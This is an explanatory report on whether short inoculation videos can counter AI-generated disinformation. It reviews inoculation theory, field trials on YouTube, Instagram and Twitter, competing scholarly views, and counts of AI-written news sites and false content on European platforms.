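# Can prebunking campaigns keep pace with AI-generated disinformation? What field studies of inoculation videos show

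## What prebunking is and how its effect is measured

Prebunking is the practice of warning people about false or manipulative content before they see it. Many campaigns now do this with videos of twenty to ninety seconds, which research groups, charities or technology companies run as ads on YouTube, Instagram or Facebook. They target misinformation, which is false or misleading content of any kind, and especially disinformation, which people spread with intent to deceive. Generative AI, software that writes text and makes images on request, has made such content cheap to produce in bulk, and researchers disagree about whether short videos can still protect a population.

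### Inoculation theory

William McGuire, an American social psychologist, developed the idea behind prebunking in the early 1960s. After the Korean War, a few American prisoners had chosen to stay with their captors, and many people blamed brainwashing. McGuire wanted to know what helps a belief withstand pressure. He suspected that beliefs nobody ever attacks are the weakest, much as a person raised in a germ-free environment has little defence against a first infection. He tested this on "cultural truisms", beliefs that nearly everyone in a society shares, such as that brushing your teeth is good for you. Some participants read more arguments for the truism, while others read a few arguments against it, each with a detailed refutation. When the truism later came under strong attack, those who had read the refuted objections were less swayed. McGuire put this down to motivation: people see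 little point in reading more arguments for something they already accept, but a weak attack gives them a reason to build a defence. In later experiments, the protection extended to objections the treatment had not mentioned.

McGuire called this inoculation, and the comparison with vaccines is still used. According to *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*, the psychological version weakens a misleading argument by presenting it with the reasons it fails, so that it prompts critical thinking without changing the reader's mind. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* adds that people must feel some threat, meaning they recognise that their position is open to attack. A forewarning is the common way to produce this threat. More threat does not necessarily bring more resistance, but there must be enough to trigger the defence.

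An early test of inoculation against misinformation dealt with climate change. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Sander van der Linden on how psychological inoculation protects against false news* (2022), van der Linden, a Cambridge psychologist, recalled showing participants the Oregon Petition, which purports to prove that scientists reject man-made global warming. He found that the petition erased everything they had just learned about the scientific consensus, but that inoculating people beforehand prevented much of that loss.

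### What an inoculation video contains

Most of the field evidence comes from tests of videos introduced in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022). The researchers worked with Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies threats to open societies, to make five animations of about ninety seconds, each on one manipulation technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks.

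The video on emotional language has the usual three parts. It opens with a forewarning, which CREST's *A psychological vaccine against misinformation*, an account of how the team built the series, describes as an immediate notice that somebody may be trying to manipulate the viewer's opinion. The refutation then explains that writers choose words that stir up outrage or fear because people in that state pay less attention to the facts. The last part is a weakened example of the technique, or "microdose". *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, a British experiment from July 2026, used a video on the same technique in which the microdose was a sad child, included to lure people into watching. Some designers put the example before the refutation.

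Roozenbeek and his colleagues kept their examples fictitious, humorous and non-political because a real partisan example would look biased, and viewers whose side it criticized would start defending that side instead of learning to recognize the technique. For Instagram, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues cut the lesson to 19 seconds and built it around one invented headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" (*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, 2026).

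### Why campaigns moved from stories to techniques

A message written against the Oregon Petition is a story prebunk because it answers one expected false claim. Jigsaw has also run campaigns of this kind. *Defanging Disinformation Campaigns in Central & Eastern Europe* describes how, in 2022, Jigsaw staff consulted more than a dozen organisations in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia and identified two narratives about Ukrainian refugees, one blaming them for the rising cost of living and the other portraying them as violent. The staff then made six videos to counter these narratives.

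Inoculating people against a particular story requires predicting it and producing new material for each one. Van der Linden said the Cambridge group looked for another approach because of the labour of making a separate inoculation for each myth. Fact-checkers have the same problem. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) point out that people can produce and spread falsehoods faster than anyone can check them one at a time. Politics adds another difficulty because the two sides often dispute the facts.

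A technique prebunk teaches people to recognize a manipulation technique that can appear in many different stories. In an early test of this approach, *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) had Americans read a mock news article that gave climate scientists and contrarians equal space, a format that makes a settled question look open. Some participants first read a short text on how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public about the science. Participants then estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. The average estimate was 63.5 percent among those who had read only the article and 70 percent among those who had read the tobacco text first. The second figure was about the same as in a control group that never saw the article (68.9 percent), so the lesson about tobacco had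 carried over to climate. Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, extended the approach with a browser game in which players pose as fake-news producers and learn six techniques, from impersonation to conspiracy theories.

Teaching a technique covers more stories, but viewers then have to spot it on their own in stories the video never mentioned. Spotting it also doesn't settle whether a story is true, because a true report can be lurid and a false one can be dry. Van der Linden and colleagues accept that content can be emotional without being fallacious, but reply that the lesson makes people aware of the pull on their feelings and leaves them to judge what is true.

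### From an advertisement to an answer

English-speaking American adults who had recently watched a news clip on YouTube were eligible for the 2022 campaign. YouTube played them one of two videos, such as an animation on emotional language, before the video they had chosen. They could skip it after five seconds, as the University of Cambridge explained in *Experiment on YouTube reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation* (2022). The campaign's reach of roughly 5.4 million people includes those who skipped, while 967,347 people watched for at least 30 seconds.

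YouTube then picked a random 30 percent of the people who had watched the video and, within 24 hours, showed each of them one question. For example, a viewer might see the headline "Horrific TV show inspiring kids to do dangerous stunts across the country!" and be asked what it contained, with four options: a command, emotional language, a false dichotomy, or none of these. Answering was optional, and nearly everyone ignored the question. The researchers collected 11,432 answers from viewers and 11,200 from a control group of users who met the same criteria and got the question but no video.

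This measurement relies on Brand Lift, which Google built so that advertisers could find out whether a campaign had made people remember or like a product. Google's *About Brand Lift* explains that the tool surveys people who saw the advertisement and eligible people who did not, and treats the difference between their answers as the effect, or lift. In Google's example, 20 percent of the control group and 40 percent of viewers answer favourably, an absolute lift of 20 percentage points. The same data give a relative lift of 100 percent, so it is worth checking which kind of lift a percentage in a press release refers to.

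Small lifts take many survey responses to detect. Google advises collecting 1,200 to 2,800 responses for a lift above four points and 20,000 to 45,000 for a lift of one point. Its reports use an 80 percent confidence interval, a looser standard than the 95 percent usual in journals. If people in the control group have already seen the campaign's video elsewhere, they answer like viewers and the measured lift shrinks.

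### Effect sizes

Academic papers usually translate lift into an effect size, so that readers can compare studies with different tests. For shares of correct answers the measure is Cohen's h, where p₁ is the share among viewers and p₂ the share in the control group:

h = 2·arcsin(√p₁) − 2·arcsin(√p₂)

If 50 percent of the control group and 55 percent of viewers answer correctly, the lift is five points and h is 0.10. If the figures are 5 and 10 percent, the lift is still five points but h is 0.19, because the share answering correctly doubles. Roozenbeek and colleagues decided in advance that the smallest effect of interest on YouTube was an h of 0.10.

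For ratings on a scale, the measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). In the tobacco experiment, the inoculated group's average was 6.5 points higher than that of the group that read only the article, and the standard deviation was about 25 points, so d is 6.5 / 25, or 0.26. If you drew one person at random from each group, the inoculated person would give the higher estimate about 57 times in 100, assuming bell-shaped distributions. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium for both measures.

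Some of the gap between a laboratory d and a platform h comes from differences in the tests, so the gap alone doesn't show that the effect collapsed outside the laboratory. Laboratory participants were paid, watched the whole video and rated ten posts straight afterwards, while YouTube users could skip the video and answered one question a median of 18 hours later. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) converts platform lift into a laboratory equivalent at a rate of roughly six to one, which is a generous estimate.

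The two settings also differ in what a correct answer shows. In the laboratory, about half the posts were neutral, which let the researchers measure discernment, or how well someone tells manipulative posts from neutral ones. If a viewer's suspicion of manipulative posts rises from 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale and her suspicion of neutral posts rises from 3 to 4, she has become more suspicious of everything but no better at telling the two apart. The YouTube test could not detect this because every headline contained a manipulation technique. It also asked viewers directly to identify the technique, and someone who can do so when asked may never think of it while scrolling. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* raises this objection to the YouTube results.

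### Everyone who was shown the video, or only those who watched

On Instagram, an even smaller share of the people reached ended up answering the poll. Van der Linden and colleagues reached 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. Only the 45,285 (12 percent) who played at least half the video were eligible for the later poll, and 403 of them answered. The control group consisted of users with birthdays in April, July or October, because Instagram's advertising tool does not allow true random assignment.

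Statisticians call this a per-protocol analysis, which counts only people who took the treatment as intended. The alternative, intention-to-treat, compares everyone assigned to the video with everyone assigned to the control, including those who skipped. The Instagram team concede that per-protocol results often show the best case. People who sit through a lesson on manipulation may already be more attentive or more interested, and the control group was not filtered this way, so part of the lift could reflect who watched rather than what they learned. The team accept this because, with 88 percent of the sample untreated, an intention-to-treat analysis can miss a real effect.

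Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, ran two campaigns on Twitter (now X). They uploaded lists of users to target, but because of the platform's privacy rules, only about 30 percent of those users entered the campaign, and about a quarter of those counted as having seen a video. This meant that at most 7.5 percent of the sample had seen one, and nobody could tell which users they were. The team found no change in what people posted, which they attribute to the small share of the sample that saw a video.

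An estimate of a campaign's effect on a population must account for whether the survey covered everyone reached or only those who watched enough of the video. Suppose a campaign reaches 100,000 people, 15,000 of them watch enough, and a survey finds a lift of ten points among those watchers. Then 1,500 more people can spot the technique, which is a lift of 1.5 points across everyone reached, provided the people who skipped the video learned nothing. Google's "lifted users" figure multiplies the survey result by the campaign's whole reach, which is sound if the people surveyed represent everyone who saw the advertisement. If the survey covered only watchers, the same calculation would give 10,000, nearly seven times the correct figure.

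### Three meanings of "keeping pace"

People who argue over whether prebunking can keep pace with AI often mean different things by "keep pace". One meaning is keeping up with the volume of false content that people and machines produce. Story prebunks can hardly do this, since each new story needs a new video and a language model can write a thousand stories in the time it takes to film one. Technique prebunks don't need a new video for each story, as long as the new stories use the old techniques.

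Prebunking's pace can also be measured against exposure, the amount of false content that people actually see. Most online content finds few readers, and false stories can't mislead people who never see them. This measure compares the number of people who see false content in a given month with the number who have watched a prebunking lesson recently enough to remember it.

The last concerns the number of people misled, which depends on how many people see a falsehood and how often seeing it leads to belief. Suppose a million people see a false story and 20 percent believe it, so 200,000 are misled. If prebunking cuts that rate to 18 percent, 20,000 fewer people are misled. But if AI raises the audience by a ninth, to about 1.11 million, the total is back at 200,000. The drop from 20 to 18 percent has to be measured separately from lift, which records only whether people recognise a technique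 when surveyed. Lift is even less direct evidence about sharing. Roozenbeek and colleagues reason in their paper on the Twitter campaigns that a video can stop someone spreading a falsehood only if that person is inclined to share it by mistake rather than out of partisanship or habit, actually watches the video, and then encounters the falsehood before the lesson fades.

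## Four views on whether prebunking can keep pace

Everyone in this debate accepts that language models have made false text cheap to write, but they disagree about what that changes. Van der Linden, Roozenbeek and their partners at Jigsaw think a lesson on manipulation techniques prepares viewers for AI-generated disinformation as well as for older material. Gordon Pennycook, a psychologist at Cornell, and his colleagues doubt that viewers apply the lesson without a reminder. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study media and persuasion, think most of the extra material will go unseen. Others, now including some developers of prebunking videos, want to change the platforms and make manipulation more expensive.

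### One lesson for many stories

The argument for technique prebunks starts from the weaknesses of fact-checking. Roozenbeek and colleagues write in their YouTube paper that a correction seldom reaches everyone who saw the claim, and many who see the correction don't believe it. Even people who accept it may keep relying on the falsehood in their reasoning, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. A lesson shown before the claim avoids these problems, but only if its makers can prepare it without knowing the story. The researchers think they can, because "different examples of misinformation often make use of the same underlying tropes". Beth Goldberg, a co-author who works at Jigsaw, told the Euronews reporter Hurst, in *YouTube clips can act like 'vaccine' against viral misinformation, large trial suggests*, that manipulative tactics "are often repeated and can therefore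 be predicted". If they are right, one video on scapegoating would apply to every story that blames a minority for some problem, however many an AI model writes.

The approach also has political appeal. People can skip the advertisements, which remove nothing from anyone's feed. Roozenbeek told Hurst that the videos make no claims about what is true, and so work for "anyone who does not appreciate being manipulated". *Prebunking*, an opinion article by Roozenbeek, Lewandowsky and van der Linden, starts from the search for remedies that do not unduly burden free expression.

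Inoculation videos are also cheap to show. A 30-second view on YouTube cost about five cents, and van der Linden and colleagues calculate that $825 buys 100,000 showings on Instagram, a tiny fraction of what political campaigns spend. According to CREST's account of the project, the gain from one short clip might seem small for an individual, but the clip could reach hundreds of millions of people. In a 2026 interview, Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Cognitive Immunity*, van der Linden applied the argument to AI, which he said was producing "an unprecedented volume of inauthentic and harmful content". He proposed what he calls cognitive immunity as the defence, and added that European guidelines for very large platforms now include psychological inoculation.

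All of this depends on new stories using techniques that people have already been taught to recognise. The YouTube team could not test whether a video on one technique protects against another, although they pointed to work by Lewandowsky and Muhsin Yesilada in which inoculation videos made people more resistant to both Islamist and Islamophobic content. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) found in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* that a browser game protected players against real viral falsehoods that used techniques from the game. But the game takes 15 minutes, ten times as long as a YouTube animation, and people have to choose to play it.

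Support for warning people in advance has also come from outside the Cambridge group. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) draw on a review of 24 randomized trials by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a Swiss-based research consortium. They conclude that preventive information is the only remedy that worked consistently. But the information in those trials differed from the Cambridge group's. It explained how AI systems produce text, warned that they make mistakes, and nudged people to think about accuracy. The results support informing people early, but leave open whether a handful of rhetorical techniques covers what a model writes. Valenzuela and Herasimenka also acknowledge that most of the trials were run under controlled conditions, and that a study takes years while AI systems change in months.

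### Learnt for the test

Pennycook's group starts from what learning researchers call the transfer problem. People who have mastered a skill in one setting often fail to apply it in another. A pupil can get every exercise right at the end of a chapter on percentages and still not notice that a shop's discount is a bad one. According to *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Nina Wang, Pennycook and three others, 2025), the usual inoculation experiment hides this problem, because participants judge posts that researchers wrote to display the feature they have just been taught. In ordinary life they would have to notice without help that a post calls for the lesson, while dozens of other posts compete for their attention.

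Wang and her colleagues put the 2022 video on emotional language into the middle of a mock social media feed and recorded what people lingered on, liked and shared. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when the feed contained no other kind of manipulation. The effect disappeared when the researchers added posts that used other techniques or filled the feed with real tweets. They consider the test lenient because nobody could skip the video, and people went straight back to scrolling afterward, so they had no time to forget the lesson. A video that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work in everyday use. They conclude that the bar for real-world impact "may be very high", and that companies should re-evaluate these videos before deploying them at scale.

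They did not test whether viewers of the video could name the technique when asked. They accept the earlier evidence that viewers can, but question how much that ability is worth. Their results from real tweets are weaker support for this doubt, because a real tweet can be emotional without being manipulative. A viewer who had understood the lesson perfectly might still like a joyful post about a wedding. The results from the mixed feed of invented posts are harder for prebunking's supporters to explain away, because its examples of manipulation were clear.

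Van der Linden and colleagues reply that mock feeds don't represent how people behave when an advertisement reaches them on a real feed, and that results from mock feeds are mixed. They cite *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023), which tested British participants with real misinformation posts on a simulated platform. Inoculation reduced engagement more than labelling posts as false did. Wang's group had already objected to an earlier simulation that showed one post at a time, because that makes it clear to participants what to apply the lesson to.

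Neither side's best evidence shows how people act unprompted on a real feed. The Instagram campaign ran on a real feed but asked users a direct question, while the Cornell experiments let people act unprompted but on a simulated feed. The Twitter campaigns tried to measure this, but too few of the targeted users saw the video for anyone to learn much from the result.

### Demand and attention as the limit

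Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded* that cheaper production raises consumption only if a product was scarce or people wanted more of it than they could get. Misinformation is already plentiful, easy to get and rarely behind a paywall, and most of it goes unnoticed. A small, very active group does most of the consuming, and its members are distinguished by low trust in institutions or strong partisanship. Conspiracy theories are available online everywhere, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries. Language models change none of this, and they don't increase the number of things people can pay attention to. The three also argue that getting a message in front of people costs more than writing it.

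They apply similar reasoning to quality. AI can make false stories more appealing, but it can also help reliable journalists. Because reliable content is so much more common, they calculate that the boost to false content would have to be 20 to 100 times larger to outweigh the boost to reliable content. That range is roughly the ratio of reliable to fake news if fake news makes up 1 to 5 percent of the news people consume. The calculation treats every item as equally important, which is doubtful, since one false rumour about a polling station can matter more than fifty accurate football reports.

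Writing after the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic Yet* against the fear that AI would flood voters with falsehoods. For this to do harm, AI must help liars more than it helps reporters, the output must reach people and hold their attention, and it must then persuade them. They grant the first condition for the sake of argument but think the fear fails on the second, because most people get their news from a few outlets they know. They concede more on chatbots. In 2023 they set aside the idea that chatbots might befriend people at scale and then mislead them as speculation, but by 2025 they listed such relationships among six concerns to answer. They accept that conversations with chatbots can change minds, though at that time it cost more to get people into such a conversation than to run an ordinary campaign.

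The attention argument seems weakest for chatbots. Valenzuela and Herasimenka note that developers are building AI text into search and messaging, and that chatbots appear substantially more persuasive than static passages. Someone who asks a chatbot a question has already given it their attention, and wanted an answer rather than misinformation.

Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, debated van der Linden on Undark's podcast *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024). He said that mass persuasion struggles even when the message is true and useful, since many people ignore hurricane warnings. A prebunking video is an advertisement, so the same doubt should apply to it. It also presumably appeals least to people who go looking for falsehoods. Simon and Altay add that, across 40 countries, people were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true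 news, which would make a general lesson in suspicion the wrong remedy. However, van der Linden and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which inoculation did not make people unduly sceptical of credible content. *How Effective Are Interventions Against Misinformation?* describes the alternative as policy work on the demand for misinformation, trust in reliable sources and democratic institutions.

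On the podcast, van der Linden first distinguished fabricated news, which may be a few percent of what people consume, from misleading content with a kernel of truth, which is far more common. He said nobody has measured one person's total exposure across all platforms, television and conversations over dinner. He added that a disinformation campaign doesn't need to convince a whole population, because one vulnerable group can decide a close election.

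They then argued about whether misinformation changes behaviour, using a 1998 paper that *The Lancet* later retracted. In it, the British physician Andrew Wakefield linked the MMR vaccine to autism. Mercier said that vaccination rates had held up through the heavy media coverage, and that people who already disliked vaccines had gone looking for reasons to oppose them. Van der Linden said the rates had dropped massively. Undark found that British rates did fall after the paper appeared, and that Americans reported more vaccine injuries. This favours van der Linden in this case, although it doesn't show how much of the fall the paper caused.

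The argument has since moved to *American Psychologist*. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, rejected the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, answered that falsehoods shape the form misbeliefs take, while polarization and mistrust produce both the demand for falsehoods and the behaviour people blame on them. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, replied that influence runs in both directions. If Altay and Mercier are right, a parent who learns from prebunking to dismiss one bad argument against a vaccine will find another and still not vaccinate their child.

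*Industrialized Deception* (2026) raises a different worry. It argues that checking a claim now takes far more resources than generating one, and that machines can manufacture a "synthetic consensus", the appearance that many people agree. Synthetic consensus would also be a problem for prebunking, since a viewer taught to spot scapegoating would find none in two hundred mild comments that all say the same thing. For now, this worry rests on a survey of specialists' opinions about what might happen.

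### Changing the platforms instead

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein introduced the terms for this position in 2022. They distinguished i-frame remedies, which help individuals choose better within existing rules, from s-frame remedies, which change the rules. They argued that their own field had focused on individuals for too long. In their view, the gains were usually small, and the promise of an easy fix drew support away from regulation, which suited companies that had reason to fear it. One of their examples was the personal carbon footprint, which the oil company BP had promoted.

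Roozenbeek, Culloty and Suiter (2023) use the same division in their review of remedies for misinformation. Prebunks, fact-checks and accuracy reminders target the individual and leave the feed as it is, while changes to a platform's recommendation algorithm target the system. In their 2022 YouTube paper, Roozenbeek and his co-authors cited research suggesting that YouTube tends to recommend extremist "gurus" who use manipulation techniques, and took this as a good reason to test their videos there. Anyone following Chater and Loewenstein would instead start by changing what YouTube recommends.

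Three years later Roozenbeek had moved some way in that direction. In the paper on the Twitter campaigns, he and his colleagues count six steps between a lesson and a change in what someone shares. These include watching the video, being open to its lesson, meeting a falsehood in time, being someone who would otherwise have shared it, and sharing by mistake rather than on purpose. If half the remaining people dropped out at each step, fewer than two in a hundred would be left. The halves are only an illustration, as nobody has measured the steps. Large-scale behavioural change, they write, is "possibly too much to expect" from light-touch videos. They say researchers must also consider changes to recommendation algorithms, and mention proposals to make manipulation more expensive, for instance by raising the cost of running large numbers of fake accounts.

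That last idea fits surprisingly well with what Simon, Altay and Mercier say. If reaching people is the hard part of spreading a falsehood, then a platform that makes it harder is acting on the step where AI has helped least. The disagreement is over whether reaching people is still hard. In an interview with Facciani, who writes the newsletter *Misguided*, van der Linden discussed how cheap it has become in the age of AI to spread inauthentic activity through fake accounts. *Industrialized Deception* adds AI agents, programs that can carry out a campaign's tasks by themselves, and calls for platforms to detect them by their behavior instead of the content of their posts.

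Roozenbeek and colleagues warn that changing what platforms show people raises concerns about free expression. It is also harder to do than prebunking, because only a platform or a legislature can change a recommendation algorithm, while a research group can buy advertisements next month. Van der Linden and colleagues begin the discussion of their Instagram study by calling system-level remedies "complex", then argue for a 19-second video.

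### Overlapping views, and Google's money

Several of these researchers hold more than one view. Van der Linden and Roozenbeek promote technique videos and also co-wrote a 2025 article in *Science* on the market for online manipulation. Pennycook, the critic of inoculation in feeds, had worked with Goldberg and Lewandowsky on the 2024 paper *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*. Van der Linden and colleagues cite it to support pairing the two, but in that study, inoculation alone did not make people better at telling true from false. Even Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledged in 2023 that media literacy education could help with AI-generated falsehoods.

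Google paid for or took part in much of the research supporting technique videos. Jigsaw funded the Instagram study and its advertising, and van der Linden and Roozenbeek disclose research funding from Jigsaw. The study's other three authors work for Reality Team, an American non-profit that runs media literacy campaigns. Goldberg is a co-author of the YouTube, Twitter and European Union studies. Google also owns YouTube, which sells the advertising space and would have to bear the cost of any change to its recommendations. This is close to the arrangement Chater and Loewenstein worry about. There is little sign that Google's involvement has biased the reported results, since the same partnership published the Twitter campaigns' failure to find an effect and reported that the YouTube result narrowly missed the threshold set in advance. Its involvement is more likely to influence which remedies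 get tested, because Google can give a university group advertising tools for a video far more comfortably than it can let the group experiment on YouTube's recommendations.

### What each view predicts

The table lists the factual questions on which the views differ. Where a view's proponents have not made an explicit prediction, the entry gives the one their argument implies.

| Question | Techniques are few (van der Linden, Roozenbeek, Lewandowsky, Jigsaw) | The lesson doesn't transfer (Wang, Pennycook) | Demand and attention set the limit (Simon, Altay, Mercier) | Platforms must change (Chater and Loewenstein; Roozenbeek in part) |
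|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI greatly increase the false content people see? | Yes, especially if "false" includes misleading content | No prediction | No, most of the extra content goes unseen | Yes, if fake accounts and agents also make reach cheap |
| How large is a campaign's effect on the people it reaches? | A few points or more, enough to matter across millions | Real when a survey asks, much smaller otherwise | Very small, as with most advertising | Small, because most people drop out before the lesson can help |
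| How long does it last? | Months for a simple lesson, longer with boosters | Any delay weakens it further | Not long, since one message rarely shifts people for good | Too briefly for most viewers to meet a falsehood in time |
| Do people use the lesson unprompted? | Yes, at least some of the time | Rarely, in a feed with varied content | Hardly ever, among those who seek out falsehoods | Too rarely to change what a platform's users share |
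| Does the lesson fit what AI writes? | Yes, because new stories reuse old techniques | Only where the manipulation is obvious, and perhaps not then | It matters little, because people choose stories that suit their views | Less and less, if producers adapt faster than lessons do |
| Would a national campaign leave noticeably fewer people misled? | Yes, if it is large and repeated | Not on present evidence | No, because mistrust and partisanship would remain | Only alongside changes to platforms and to the cost of manipulation |

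## How much false content AI adds, and how much of it people see

The number of websites publishing machine-written news has grown fast since 2023, though estimates of how fast vary by source. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, found 49 in its first count in April 2023. Weeks later, MediaPost, an advertising trade publication, reported a new total of 125. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, put NewsGuard's count at 3,006 sites in 16 languages in March 2026.

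NewsGuard's list of AI-generated sites grew 61-fold in three years, but some of that growth comes from better searching. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, NewsGuard's analysts at first searched for phrases that chatbots tend to produce, then ran a text classifier on the sites they found. This method would have missed a site whose owner had deleted those phrases. NewsGuard now uses a detector from Pangram Labs alongside its own analysts. NewsGuard (2026) reported that the list had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month.

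The list doesn't count false stories either. A site qualifies if AI writes much of its content, nobody oversees that content properly, it looks like an ordinary news outlet, and it doesn't disclose the AI. None of these conditions concerns accuracy, so a site that rewrites correct sports results could qualify, though NewsGuard says these sites are often the source of false claims about health and politicians.

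A French count suggests that NewsGuard's total is much too low. Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist who began looking into AI news sites in early 2024, had identified more than 15,000 French ones by July 2026, according to *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026). Fewer than 300 operators run most of them. Many of the articles translate or paraphrase real journalism to rank in Google Discover, a personalised feed of articles, and earn advertising money. Much of this plagiarises accurate reporting, which harms newspapers but doesn't mislead readers about the news.

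Someone who wants to mislead people can use AI to produce false articles quickly. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers used a public language model to write 102 false articles about vaccines and e-cigarettes in 65 minutes. The articles averaged about 170 words, closer to a social media post than a news story. Baydili and colleagues caution that the test measured only production, not whether anyone read the articles or acted on them.

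### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines what AI changed for a single producer, DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its operators copied stories almost word for word from a few other sites until 20 September 2023, when they began using a language model to rewrite stories instead. The researchers could date the switch because some articles still contained notes from the model. They collected a nearly complete record of the site's posts and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

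Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times its level in the site's busier months before it. The researchers chose that baseline because output had fallen in the two months before the switch, and using those months would have exaggerated the effect. They cannot rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as by hiring people. The site also drew on a wider range of sources. An index of topic variety rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but it averages the mix of topics within each article, so it is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more topics.

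The team tested whether the faster production had made the articles worse. They picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made readers agree more with the main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The operators used GPT-3, which is now several generations old, so a producer starting today could probably do better.

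Most of the extra output was filler. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten news served mainly to make the site look genuine, while the operation used the site to plant a little over a dozen invented stories, most of them about Ukrainian corruption. They measured what the site published, not how many people read it. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated one of the invented stories, that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. It spread because people with audiences of their own passed it on, and publishing more background articles would not have had the same effect.

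The best-known operation from before generative AI also suggests that output and audience are only loosely linked. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency employed about 400 people in 2016, published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. DC Weekly, a single website, averaged about 650 articles a week over the period Wack and colleagues studied, but nobody has suggested that it had a comparable audience. Its articles also took less work to produce than memes or fake personas, because they were built on copied material.

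### What people see on six platforms

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) provides the most useful measurement of exposure. Fact-checkers led by Science Feedback, a non-profit that works with scientists to check claims, labelled 500 posts per platform in each of France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The posts dated from October 2025. The researchers sampled them in proportion to their views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be included as one with 10,000. The share of the sample that a type of post makes up therefore approximates its share of what people saw, which a count of websites cannot show.

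The table shows how much of the content was false and how much of the false content used AI images or video. The spring figures come from Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe*, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

| Platform | False share, spring 2025 | False share, October 2025 | Share of the false posts with AI images or video | AI-made false posts as a share of all posts |
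|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | about 20% | 25.0% | 24% | 6.0% |
| YouTube | about 8% | 12.3% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | about 13% | 14.9% | 7% | 1.0% |
| X | about 11% | 10.6% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | about 8% | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | about 2% | 1.0% | none found | none found |

These percentages cover only posts about the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics, not entertainment or sport. Half of the search terms were phrases common in misleading posts, such as "climate scam" or "vaccine side effects". If a tenth of what someone watches on TikTok concerns these five topics, a false share of 25 percent is about 2.5 percent of everything they watch there. But the figures leave out what the fact-checkers called borderline posts, which support a misleading story without stating a clear falsehood. Adding these and abusive posts raises TikTok's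 share to 43 percent.

Between spring and October, TikTok's false share rose by about five points. AI-made posts accounted for six points in October, so they could explain the whole rise, but the first survey didn't record AI use, so it is unclear how many of the six points were new. YouTube's false share rose by about four points, and AI-made posts accounted for only 2.3, so other false content must have grown too. The false shares on X and Instagram hardly changed.

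The fact-checkers counted only images and video because they can't reliably recognise machine-written text by eye. Their count probably misses the most AI content on X and Facebook, where people post more text. Only 16.5 percent of the AI-made false posts carried a visible AI label, and nearly all the labelled posts were on TikTok.

### How concentrated the audience is

Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that most false content goes unseen rests partly on the finding that a small group of people consumes most of it. According to *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, which cites work by Grinberg and colleagues, 1 percent of Twitter users were exposed to 80 percent of the fake news there during the 2016 American election, and 0.1 percent were responsible for 80 percent of the misinformation in circulation. If AI only gives that 1 percent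 more to read, it adds many views of false content but reaches few new people.

It is unclear whether this still holds. In 2016, Twitter users mostly saw posts from accounts they had chosen to follow, or posts those accounts had shared. TikTok picks videos for its users, which could spread falsehoods to people who don't look for them, or concentrate them further by showing more of them to people already interested. Answering this would require records of what individual people saw, and platforms rarely share even simpler data. Science Feedback asked all six for a random sample of posts, and only LinkedIn supplied one.

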